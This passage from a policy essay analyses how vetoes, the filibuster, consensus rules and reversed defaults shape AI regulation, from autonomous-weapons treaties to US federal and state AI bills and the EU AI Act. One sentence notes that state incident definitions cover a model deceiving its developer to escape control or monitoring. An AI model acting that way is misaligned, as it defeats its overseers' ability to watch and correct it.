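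A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *m* be the share of autonomous weapons that belongs to the members of a treaty, *r* the proportion by which the treaty reduces the harm those weapons do, and *t* the reduction among countries that stay outside. The total reduction is

*mr* + (1−*m*)*t*.

Suppose the treaty's members own 20% of the weapons, each weapon does equal harm, and the treaty halves the harm from their weapons. If outsiders ignore it, total harm falls by 10%. A weak text that every country accepted would do better if it reduced harm by more than 10% everywhere, but it would achieve nothing if it changed nobody's behaviour. If shame also led outsiders to reduce the harm from their weapons by 5%, the treaty would reduce total harm by 14%.

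The case for consensus therefore holds only if *t* is small and the agreed text has some real effect. The experts' report gives little reason to expect a real effect, because it mostly restates duties that countries already have. The size of *t* is easier to judge, from treaties that countries have made without the great powers.

The share *m* might also be larger than the argument suggests. In October 2026 a group of 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, and Bot Mutiny lists among them France, Germany and Italy, which have large arms industries.

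### Landmines and cluster munitions

In 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate a ban outside the convention. Their rules let a two-thirds majority decide when they could not reach consensus. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, did not get them, and did not join the treaty. In December 1997, 14 months after Canada's invitation, 122 countries signed it.

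Russia, China and India stayed out too, but the treaty also affected countries that didn't join. Legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, and the United States has hardly used them since 1991, although it never joined. So *t* was well above zero for one of the countries that mattered most.

However, the mine ban treaty did not restrain Russia, which has laid mines across Ukraine. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Their withdrawal is the best evidence for Japan's argument, since a ban is hard to keep when a dangerous neighbour has not accepted it.

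Norway bypassed the veto in the same way for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It began separate talks in 2007, and 107 countries adopted a ban in May 2008, again without the United States, Russia or China. According to a paper for the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), the treaty has strengthened the norm against the weapons, but membership is growing more slowly, one country has withdrawn, and the weapons are still being used, transferred and produced.

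The next negotiation in the older forum allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia and China, backed a weaker protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980, but would have covered countries that owned most of the world's stocks. Supporters of the stronger treaty used the consensus rule to block it. About 50 states refused to agree, mainly because they thought the protocol would make the newer weapons respectable and weaken the full ban.

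Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than either of these. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous, possibly without anyone outside the army knowing. Armies also expect far more from autonomy than they did from mines, so countries would be giving up more. A ban would probably influence countries that didn't join less than the landmine ban did, though a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might carry enough moral force to have some effect.

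### The General Assembly route

The majority could also ask the General Assembly to start negotiations. States have used the Assembly to get past a veto before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. A week later its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

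Russia never joined the treaty, and the United States signed it but later renounced it. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020. A major power that won't support a treaty at the start may therefore accept it later, whereas under consensus there would have been no treaty for China to join.

With 163 votes for its October resolution, the majority seems to have enough support to try this with autonomous weapons. So far it has used the Assembly only to urge the convention's parties to negotiate. Løvold thinks states serious about new rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The veto in Geneva delays these states because they keep hoping to bring in Russia and the United States, which seems a poor reason to keep waiting after 13 years.

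### Do the blocking states need protection?

The states that voted against the Assembly's resolution are a minority, at 5 of the 177 that voted or abstained. But a new protocol would bind them only if they joined it, so the United States doesn't need a veto to keep its drones. The ten representatives in the archive example did need one, because without it the other ninety could publish the ceremonies of the people the ten represented.

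A treaty could still put pressure on countries outside it. Allies that joined might refuse to take part in certain joint operations, and customers might stop buying the weapons. Such pressure could matter a great deal to Israel, which has hostile neighbours, so it has a real interest in avoiding it. But Israel has stayed out of the landmine treaty and withstood the same kind of pressure. A veto goes further than staying out, because it stops other countries from using the convention to make rules for themselves.

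Civilians in the places where armies will use these weapons have the most to fear from a bad decision. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued before the conference that a failure to act would leave them dangerously exposed. Their governments also have a veto, and in 2011 some states used theirs to keep a weak rule on cluster munitions out of international law. They could do the same to any text from the experts that made autonomous weapons look acceptable. But a veto cannot help them get a new restriction, and in Geneva the countries that could accept having no agreement were the ones building the weapons.

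## Gridlock over AI law in the United States

One country can block a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Blocking a bill in Congress usually takes more opponents, but they have more places to do it. Critics of high thresholds would expect these obstacles to favour AI developers, because development continues when no bill passes. Congress has passed no binding safety rules for advanced AI, but it has also failed to pass the law much of the technology industry wanted, which would have cancelled the states' own AI rules.

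### Where a bill can stop

A bill becomes federal law when the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100 members) pass the same text and the president signs it. Opponents can stop it at five main stages. The figures assume that every member votes.

| Stage | Who can stop the bill | How supporters can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair, by never holding a vote | In the House, 218 members can sign a petition that forces a floor vote |
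| House floor | The majority party's leaders, by not calling a vote, or 218 members who vote no | The same petition, if the leaders are the obstacle |
| Senate debate | 41 senators | 60 votes to end the debate |
| Agreement between the chambers | Either chamber, by refusing the other's text | A compromise that both pass |
| President | The president, with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives | A two-thirds vote in each chamber |

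Senators can usually prevent a final vote on a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 votes, three-fifths of all senators, so an absence counts against the bill. The final vote takes only a simple majority. Senators seldom have to make long speeches any more, since leaders tend to drop a bill that lacks 60 votes.

Some budget bills are exempt from this rule. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate limits debate on these bills, so a simple majority can pass them. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of them.

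If a bill had an 80% chance of getting through each of the five stages, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of becoming law.

### The SAFE AI Act's chances

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main federal proposals on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in strength. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which reverses the usual default.

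The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Their chances in the House should then improve, because Democrats will run the committees and decide which bills get a vote.

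Passing the bill is harder in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats (Phillips, 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*). If all 56 support it, the number of Republican senators it needs depends on whether the filibuster applies and whether President Trump vetoes the bill.

| | Trump signs the bill | Trump vetoes the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The 60-vote rule stays | 4 Republicans | 11 Republicans |
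| A simple majority can end debate | None | 11 Republicans |

After a veto, the sponsors would also need 290 votes in the House.

Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, who thinks Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is the only Republican likely to join Democrats on most bills. But AI splits Congress along party lines less than most subjects do. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill. Finding four Republicans therefore looks difficult but possible, though finding 11 who would defy a president of their own party looks very unlikely.

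Trump might not veto every AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he still opposed regulation in mid-September, but the MONITOR Act would largely write into law what his administration already does.

Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Trump signed it in July 2027, most of the rules would start in January 2029. At the pace METR most recently estimated, AI time horizons would double five times in between. The sponsors wrote this delay into the draft, so no voting rule causes it.

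### The fight to cancel state AI laws

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. The obstacles to a federal safety law also hinder pre-emption.

Technology companies have wanted pre-emption because states pass so many rules. According to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them. The group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

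In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. An ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, but it was subject to the Byrd rule, which restricts provisions unrelated to the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee, worried about this rule, rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. A state could then have kept its laws by declining the money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove even this weaker version.

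The 60-vote rule therefore helped weaken the moratorium but did not defeat it, because a simple majority could have kept it in the bill. The idea was also less unpopular than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it too, after a compromise with another Republican collapsed.

By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass pre-emption, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous".

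An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make keeping one more expensive. Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the Great American AI Act, a bargain that combined federal rules for advanced AI with a three-year pre-emption of state laws. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) he judged that it would do more harm than good because it would cancel so many state laws.

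States would have both gained and lost by exchanging their definitions of a critical safety incident for the draft's. The draft didn't require actual harm, whereas the California and New York laws did, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. However, the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, which the state laws included.

Pre-emption then shrank with each version. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan turned this into a federal minimum that let stronger state laws stand. The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would also leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so Trahan may have lost some of the Republican support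 she needs by making this change.

Calhoun would have expected a deal here, because each side can block what the other wants. Senators were discussing one in September, a draft bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026). That month, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations urged the Senate not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI, 2026).

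As in Geneva, though, those who can block a deal can also accept having none, because without one, companies avoid a federal regulator and safety groups keep the state laws.

### What the states did instead

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state law requires this.

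These laws can affect the whole industry, since anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes to comply with California law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 will influence AI governance across the country and abroad. But the states have regulated only part of what federal inaction left open to them. The three laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and none requires a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

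In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers who failed to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models.

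The state senate had passed the bill by 30 votes to 9 and the assembly by 48 to 16. An override would have required two thirds of all members, which is 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 assembly members, and the legislature never attempted one. In the assembly, the bill's supporters had 75% of the votes cast but only 60% of all members, because 16 members hadn't voted. If legislators had voted the same way on an override, it would have failed there because of those missing votes.

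The veto also influenced later bills. State bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. Like SB 1047, it targets models that take enormous computing power to train, so his objection to targeting large models was evidently not decisive. He was more willing to accept such a law when it required less of developers.

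In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul got the RAISE Act weakened without having to veto it. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and she signed the bill after its sponsors agreed to reduce the maximum to $1 million. Permanent members of the UN Security Council weaken drafts in the same way. The actions of these two governors are clearer evidence that vetoes have favoured AI developers than anything in the Senate's record, because in both cases a majority had already passed a stronger bill.

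### The filibuster's record

The Senate had no formal way to end debate for most of the nineteenth century. In 1917 it adopted a rule allowing a two-thirds vote to end debate, and in 1975 it lowered the threshold to 60 votes. In *Politics or Principle?* (1997), the political scientists Sarah Binder and Steven Smith identified 30 measures that filibusters derailed between 1917 and 1994. Half concerned civil rights, including bills to let the federal government prosecute lynching and to ban poll taxes, which kept many poor people, Black and white, from voting.

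White southern senators were a minority in the Senate, and the rule protected their power to block these bills. Most of the Black southerners whom the bills would have helped could not vote. Calhoun's veto would have had the same flaw. In 1964 southern senators held up the Civil Rights Act for about 60 working days until 71 senators voted to end the debate, four more than they needed.

The count of thirty measures in nearly eight decades excludes bills that leaders dropped because they expected a filibuster. Senators also use the tactic far more often now.

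Defenders of the 60-vote rule say it prevents abrupt reversals. Kyrsten Sinema, then a Democratic senator, argued in 2021 that without it each new majority would undo the last one's laws. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are Democrats ready to kill the filibuster?* that some senators still worry that ending the rule would be a "double-edged sword". The worry makes sense for AI, because if one Congress created a licensing system in 2027 and the next abolished it in 2029, developers would have spent heavily to comply with rules that no longer existed, and the regulator would have barely begun its work.

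However, when Congress passes nothing, presidents make policy by executive order, and orders can change faster than laws. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in 2025. According to Bullock, the Trump administration then spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, but changed its approach after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

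The filibuster has therefore not given AI developers or the public a stable federal policy. Without the filibuster, Congress might have reversed itself as well, but a new law would at least have needed a vote in both chambers.

### How much is due to voting rules?

The 60-vote rule applies only in the Senate, but the 11 AI bills that Saxena counted stalled in the House. House leaders may not bother with a bill they expect the Senate to block, so the filibuster could still have had some effect. But 218 House members could have forced a vote and did not.

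Party control is a simpler explanation for the gridlock. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency throughout 2025 and 2026, and Trump opposed regulation. Legislators also disagreed about what a law should contain, especially whether it should pre-empt state laws. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their AI laws.

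Research on Congress in general supports this explanation. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee studied parties that controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency since the 1990s. They attributed only about a third of these parties' failures to pass their priorities to the filibuster, and most of the rest to disagreement within the party. But a threatened filibuster can widen such disagreements, because members have little reason to settle the details of a bill that won't pass. The filibuster's true share may therefore be somewhat higher.

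Lobbying is harder to separate from the voting rules, because lobbyists can try to stop a bill at each stage where it can be blocked. A company may need to persuade only one committee chair to block a bill. But industry lobbyists sometimes lose. They failed to save the moratorium in 2025, and in May 2026 the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

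AI companies do not always oppose regulation, either. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that the biggest ones are "clamoring for regulation". A company can sincerely want federal rules and still prefer weak ones that override state laws.

I think party control and disagreement explain most of Congress's inaction on AI up to the end of 2026, and the 60-vote rule explains much less. Together, these obstacles favoured developers, because the state laws require less of them than the leading federal bills would. But developers would have gained more if Congress had passed the moratorium.

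### After the November 2026 elections

When Democrats take over both chambers in January, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. This removes the obstacle that stopped most AI bills in 2026. The president's veto and the Senate's 60-vote rule will remain, and the rule will matter more once a majority that wants to pass a law is four votes short.

Democrats could change the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, so with 56 seats they could do it even if five of their own senators voted against it. Bernstein thinks 56 is "just about the perfect number" for this, though he expects the filibuster to end only if Democrats also win the presidency in 2028. Greene (2026) writes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that the party is divided. Chris Van Hollen, a senator who campaigned against the filibuster, has just lost his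 bid to lead the Senate Democrats.

Trump has also called for ending the filibuster, but his veto would remain. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) warns that the veto could make even the most sweeping reform ineffective until 2029. Any AI bill he opposes would need 67 votes in the Senate with or without the filibuster. Ending the filibuster would help only a bill that he would sign and that fewer than four Republican senators supported.

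Meanwhile, the six companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December and to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The elections also change whom the filibuster protects. With 53 senators, Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to cancel state AI laws through an ordinary bill, so the 60-vote rule helped people who wanted to restrain developers. From January the Democratic majority can protect those laws without the filibuster, which will mainly help developers who want to avoid federal regulation. But if Democrats abolish the filibuster, a later Republican majority could cancel the state laws without Democratic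 votes.

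## Rules under which inaction brings regulation

Przeworski suggested in 2009 that a voting rule could favour something other than the status quo, but he knew of no examples. A few rules come close to doing this, and one of them had been in force for 14 years by then.

Under a reversed default, a measure takes effect unless enough voters stop it. Suppose the 100-seat assembly is considering a restriction on AI, and every member either supports or opposes it.

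| Rule | Supporters the restriction needs | Opponents needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 |
| Reversed simple majority | 50 | 51 |
| Reversed two thirds | 34 | 67 |
| Reversed consensus | 1 | 100 |

Under a reversed rule, the developers' allies have to assemble the votes, so a high threshold hinders them. By the formula *a*/(*a*+*b*), a reversed two-thirds rule is about right when each supporter of a restriction would lose twice as much without it as each opponent would lose with it.

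### Trade rulings that stand unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the strongest reversed default of this kind. When one government accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case and writes a report, which the members then adopt. Under the GATT, the agreement that came before the WTO, adoption needed consensus, so the losing country could veto the ruling. In 1988 the European Economic Community admitted that this made a party "both judge and jury in its own case" (Lamp 2025, *Arrested norm development*).

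Since 1995, WTO members have had to adopt a dispute report unless they all agree to reject it. The loser would have to persuade every other member, including the winner, to block a report, so adoption is almost automatic. The WTO argues that this stops powerful countries from using their political weight to change the outcome. A similar rule covers the creation of panels, except that a country can refuse the first request. In November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs, but it cannot block a second one alone.

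The weak point was the World Trade Organization's appeals court, the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Appointing a judge requires an ordinary consensus, so a single member can block it. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, but no one can hear the appeal, and the members cannot adopt the panel's report while it is pending.

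According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia proposed that November, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. Some members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals instead, but this helps only when both sides of a dispute accept arbitration.

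The founders of the WTO reversed the default for rulings but not for judges. If judges had stayed in office until the members agreed on successors, the American veto would have left the court open, but any country could also have kept a favourite judge in office by blocking a successor.

The United States has a serious complaint. It argues that the Appellate Body invented obligations no country had accepted, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Under the GATT, a country could block a ruling that it thought misread the rules. WTO members can correct a misreading only by adopting their own interpretation. This formally requires a three-quarters majority, but in practice all members must agree. Lamp finds that they never adopted one in 30 years.

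Andrew Stoler, one of the American negotiators, recalled that they tried to make the power to adopt interpretations unusable because they feared that developing countries would use it to unwind the agreements. The United States later had no practical way to overturn the rulings it disliked, so it disabled the court. This is good evidence that a reversed default can entrench bad decisions, or at least decisions that a powerful member thinks are bad. If an AI regulator's rules took effect unless everyone objected, a rule based on a mistake about the technology could last as long as those rulings.

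### Budget fines in the European Union

The European Union (EU) reversed the default in its rules on budget deficits in 2011, during the euro crisis. Countries that use the euro are supposed to limit their deficits, but under the old rules each step towards a fine needed approval from a qualified majority of finance ministers, a supermajority that takes population into account. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not get that majority for its next step against France and Germany, so the ministers suspended both cases.

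Under the 2011 rules, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority is at least 55% of those countries, with at least 65% of their combined population. France and Germany could no longer stop a fine with a blocking minority.

The first real test came in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their deficits. Spain faced a fine of more than €2 billion, but the Commission recommended a fine of zero for both countries, citing the difficult economy and their reforms. The reversed rule also applied to this recommendation, so it took effect when the ministers did not reject it.

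The EU had never fined a country for an excessive deficit by 2024, when it next reformed its budget rules. The threat of a fine may still have made some governments more careful. But the reversal mainly moved power from the ministers to the Commission, which was also reluctant to punish governments. An automatic penalty for AI developers would have the same weakness if an official had to start the process.

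### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, so the negotiators included a "snapback". Any country still in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

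France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a draft to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes and received four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Nine members voted against it and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned.

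The reversed default almost certainly decided the result. If all nine opponents of the draft had supported a new resolution imposing sanctions, they would have had just enough votes to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. Under the snapback, a Russian veto was useless because Russia itself needed a resolution to pass.

This gives great power to whoever can start the process. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that Russia said the snapback had no legal basis and called the three European countries "chronic violators" of the deal. China blamed the United States, which had abandoned the deal in 2018. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback itself in 2020, nearly all the other Council members held that it had lost that right by leaving the deal.

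The snapback also could not make countries enforce the sanctions. In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China declared that the European move was legally flawed and that the 2015 resolution had expired. A similar clause in an AI treaty could restore limits on chip sales to a country that hid a large training run, but the limits would achieve little if the main chip producers ignored them.

### The start date of the EU AI Act

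The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 if lawmakers did nothing. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Anyone who wanted a delay therefore needed a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council of the EU, where national governments vote. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35% of the population could have kept the original date.

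Supporters of a delay had enough votes to pass it. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Changing the AI Act's dates took about eight months, while passing the Act had taken more than three years.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
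| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay applied to only part of the Act. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and the last row of the table lists a new restriction.

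For some systems, however, the delay could become a permanent exemption. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling copies. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 will be exempt from duties it would have faced under the original date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies update AI systems often, so many of these exemptions may not last long, but they give companies a reason to keep old designs.

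Lawmakers justified the delay by noting that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. This is reasonable, because companies would otherwise have spent heavily on duties before anyone had told them how to comply. But it means that a fixed date holds only if the preparations are finished in time. The European Commission had first proposed to start the duties when standards or other support became available, which would have made regulation depend even more on the people writing the standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

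The AI Act's procedure for adding uses to the high-risk list is closer to what Przeworski imagined. The Commission can add a use, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An objection needs a qualified majority in the Council or a majority of all members of the Parliament, which is 361 of 720. As Vermeule noted, absences count against a motion that needs a majority of all members, so members of the Parliament who stay away help the change take effect.

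This procedure could limit drift, because the Commission can update the list as the technology changes, without a new law. But the default favours whatever the Commission proposes, and that can include looser rules. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where companies can skip some of the Act's requirements because other EU laws give equal protection, and those changes will also take effect unless someone objects.

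### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. If the law is a restriction, inaction removes it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, for example, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But when an exemption expires, the restriction returns. Under the Great American AI Act, states could have enforced their AI laws again after three years unless Congress extended the pre-emption.

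Congress might well have extended it. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. People who benefit from an exemption have time to organise before it expires, and by then they can argue that an industry has come to depend on it.

### Approval before release

Under approval rules, such as the one in the MONITOR Act, each product is prohibited by default until it is approved. The Statement on Superintelligence goes further, because a whole line of research would stay prohibited if scientists could not agree.

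The way the law treats an undecided application can determine whether a product is sold. Under an American law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted to stop it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed the application, kept finding it incomplete, and each time the company had to start the 60 days again. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no new drug could go on sale without the FDA's approval. Thalidomide stayed off the American market because Kelsey was persistent, but under the new law it would have stayed off even if the FDA had done nothing.

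An AI approval law with a 30-day deadline could work like either version. An understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through if its silence counts as consent, and hold up useful ones if it counts as refusal. Some of the harm from those delays will fall on patients whom a medical model would have helped.

Some approval rules also have a second default, which applies if deadlock continues. In the EU, a company needs authorisation to sell a genetically modified crop. On 4 June 2026 the Commission put three draft decisions to a committee of national officials, two of them to allow new soybeans, and the votes produced "no opinion", according to the European Union's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). "No opinion" means there was no qualified majority for or against. The drafts then go to an appeal committee, and if that is deadlocked too, the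 Commission can decide alone. It has usually authorised the crop, so deadlock between countries delays a new crop but seldom keeps it out.

### Getting a reversed default adopted

A reversed default first has to pass under the ordinary rule, which gives its opponents a chance to block it. The WTO's members accepted automatic rulings as part of a much larger trade agreement, in which they also promised to bring disputes to the WTO instead of retaliating on their own. Russia and China accepted the snapback in a deal that lifted sanctions they wanted to end. The euro countries changed their rules during a debt crisis, when they urgently needed to reassure lenders. In all three cases, governments that gave up a power to block got something they wanted in return.

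The MONITOR Act offers its opponents much less. The draft that senators discussed in September 2026 was closer to such a bargain. But supporters of state AI laws would have had to give up protection they already had in exchange for a federal blocking power that a reluctant administration might never use.

If a reversed default passes, its designers have to decide how hard it should be to undo. Governments moved the AI Act's start date within months once enough of them wanted to, while the WTO's members could not correct rulings even when those rulings caused a crisis. The snapback partly avoided both problems. No later vote could easily remove it, but it was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the Europeans used it about seven weeks before that date.

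### Letting a minority force a vote

A minority can also have the power to raise a question but not to settle it. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) studies rules that let fewer than half the voters take a positive step. One fifth of the members present in either chamber of Congress can demand a recorded vote, and in some American states a set share of voters can put a question on the ballot. Under the Supreme Court's rule of four, four justices can have the Court hear a case, but the other five can still decide it against them.

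Vermeule's main argument is that rules that let a minority force action make the majority answer for its decisions in public. The House of Representatives has at times let a minority force a bill out of committee, but this now takes a majority. If one third were enough, 145 members could have brought any of the 11 stalled AI bills to the floor. The bills might have lost, but their opponents would have had to vote against them openly. A one-third rule would burden developers much less than a reversed default, so it might be easier to adopt. It would also do less for people who need a law, because a majority could keep voting no.

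One objection is that the majority can reverse whatever the minority does. Vermeule replies that other rules and customs can protect the minority's decision, and that a legislature can reserve minority powers for steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information. Under the Seven Member Rule, for instance, a minority on certain congressional committees can require the executive branch to hand over information. In the 100-seat assembly, 20 members could have the power to make a regulator publish its safety tests of an AI model, and the other 80 could not undo the disclosure once the results were public.

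But a model's weights are information too. If the same 20 members could order the weights published, a small minority could do permanent harm that everyone else opposed. The power would have to cover the test results but exclude the weights and any details that would help someone misuse the model.
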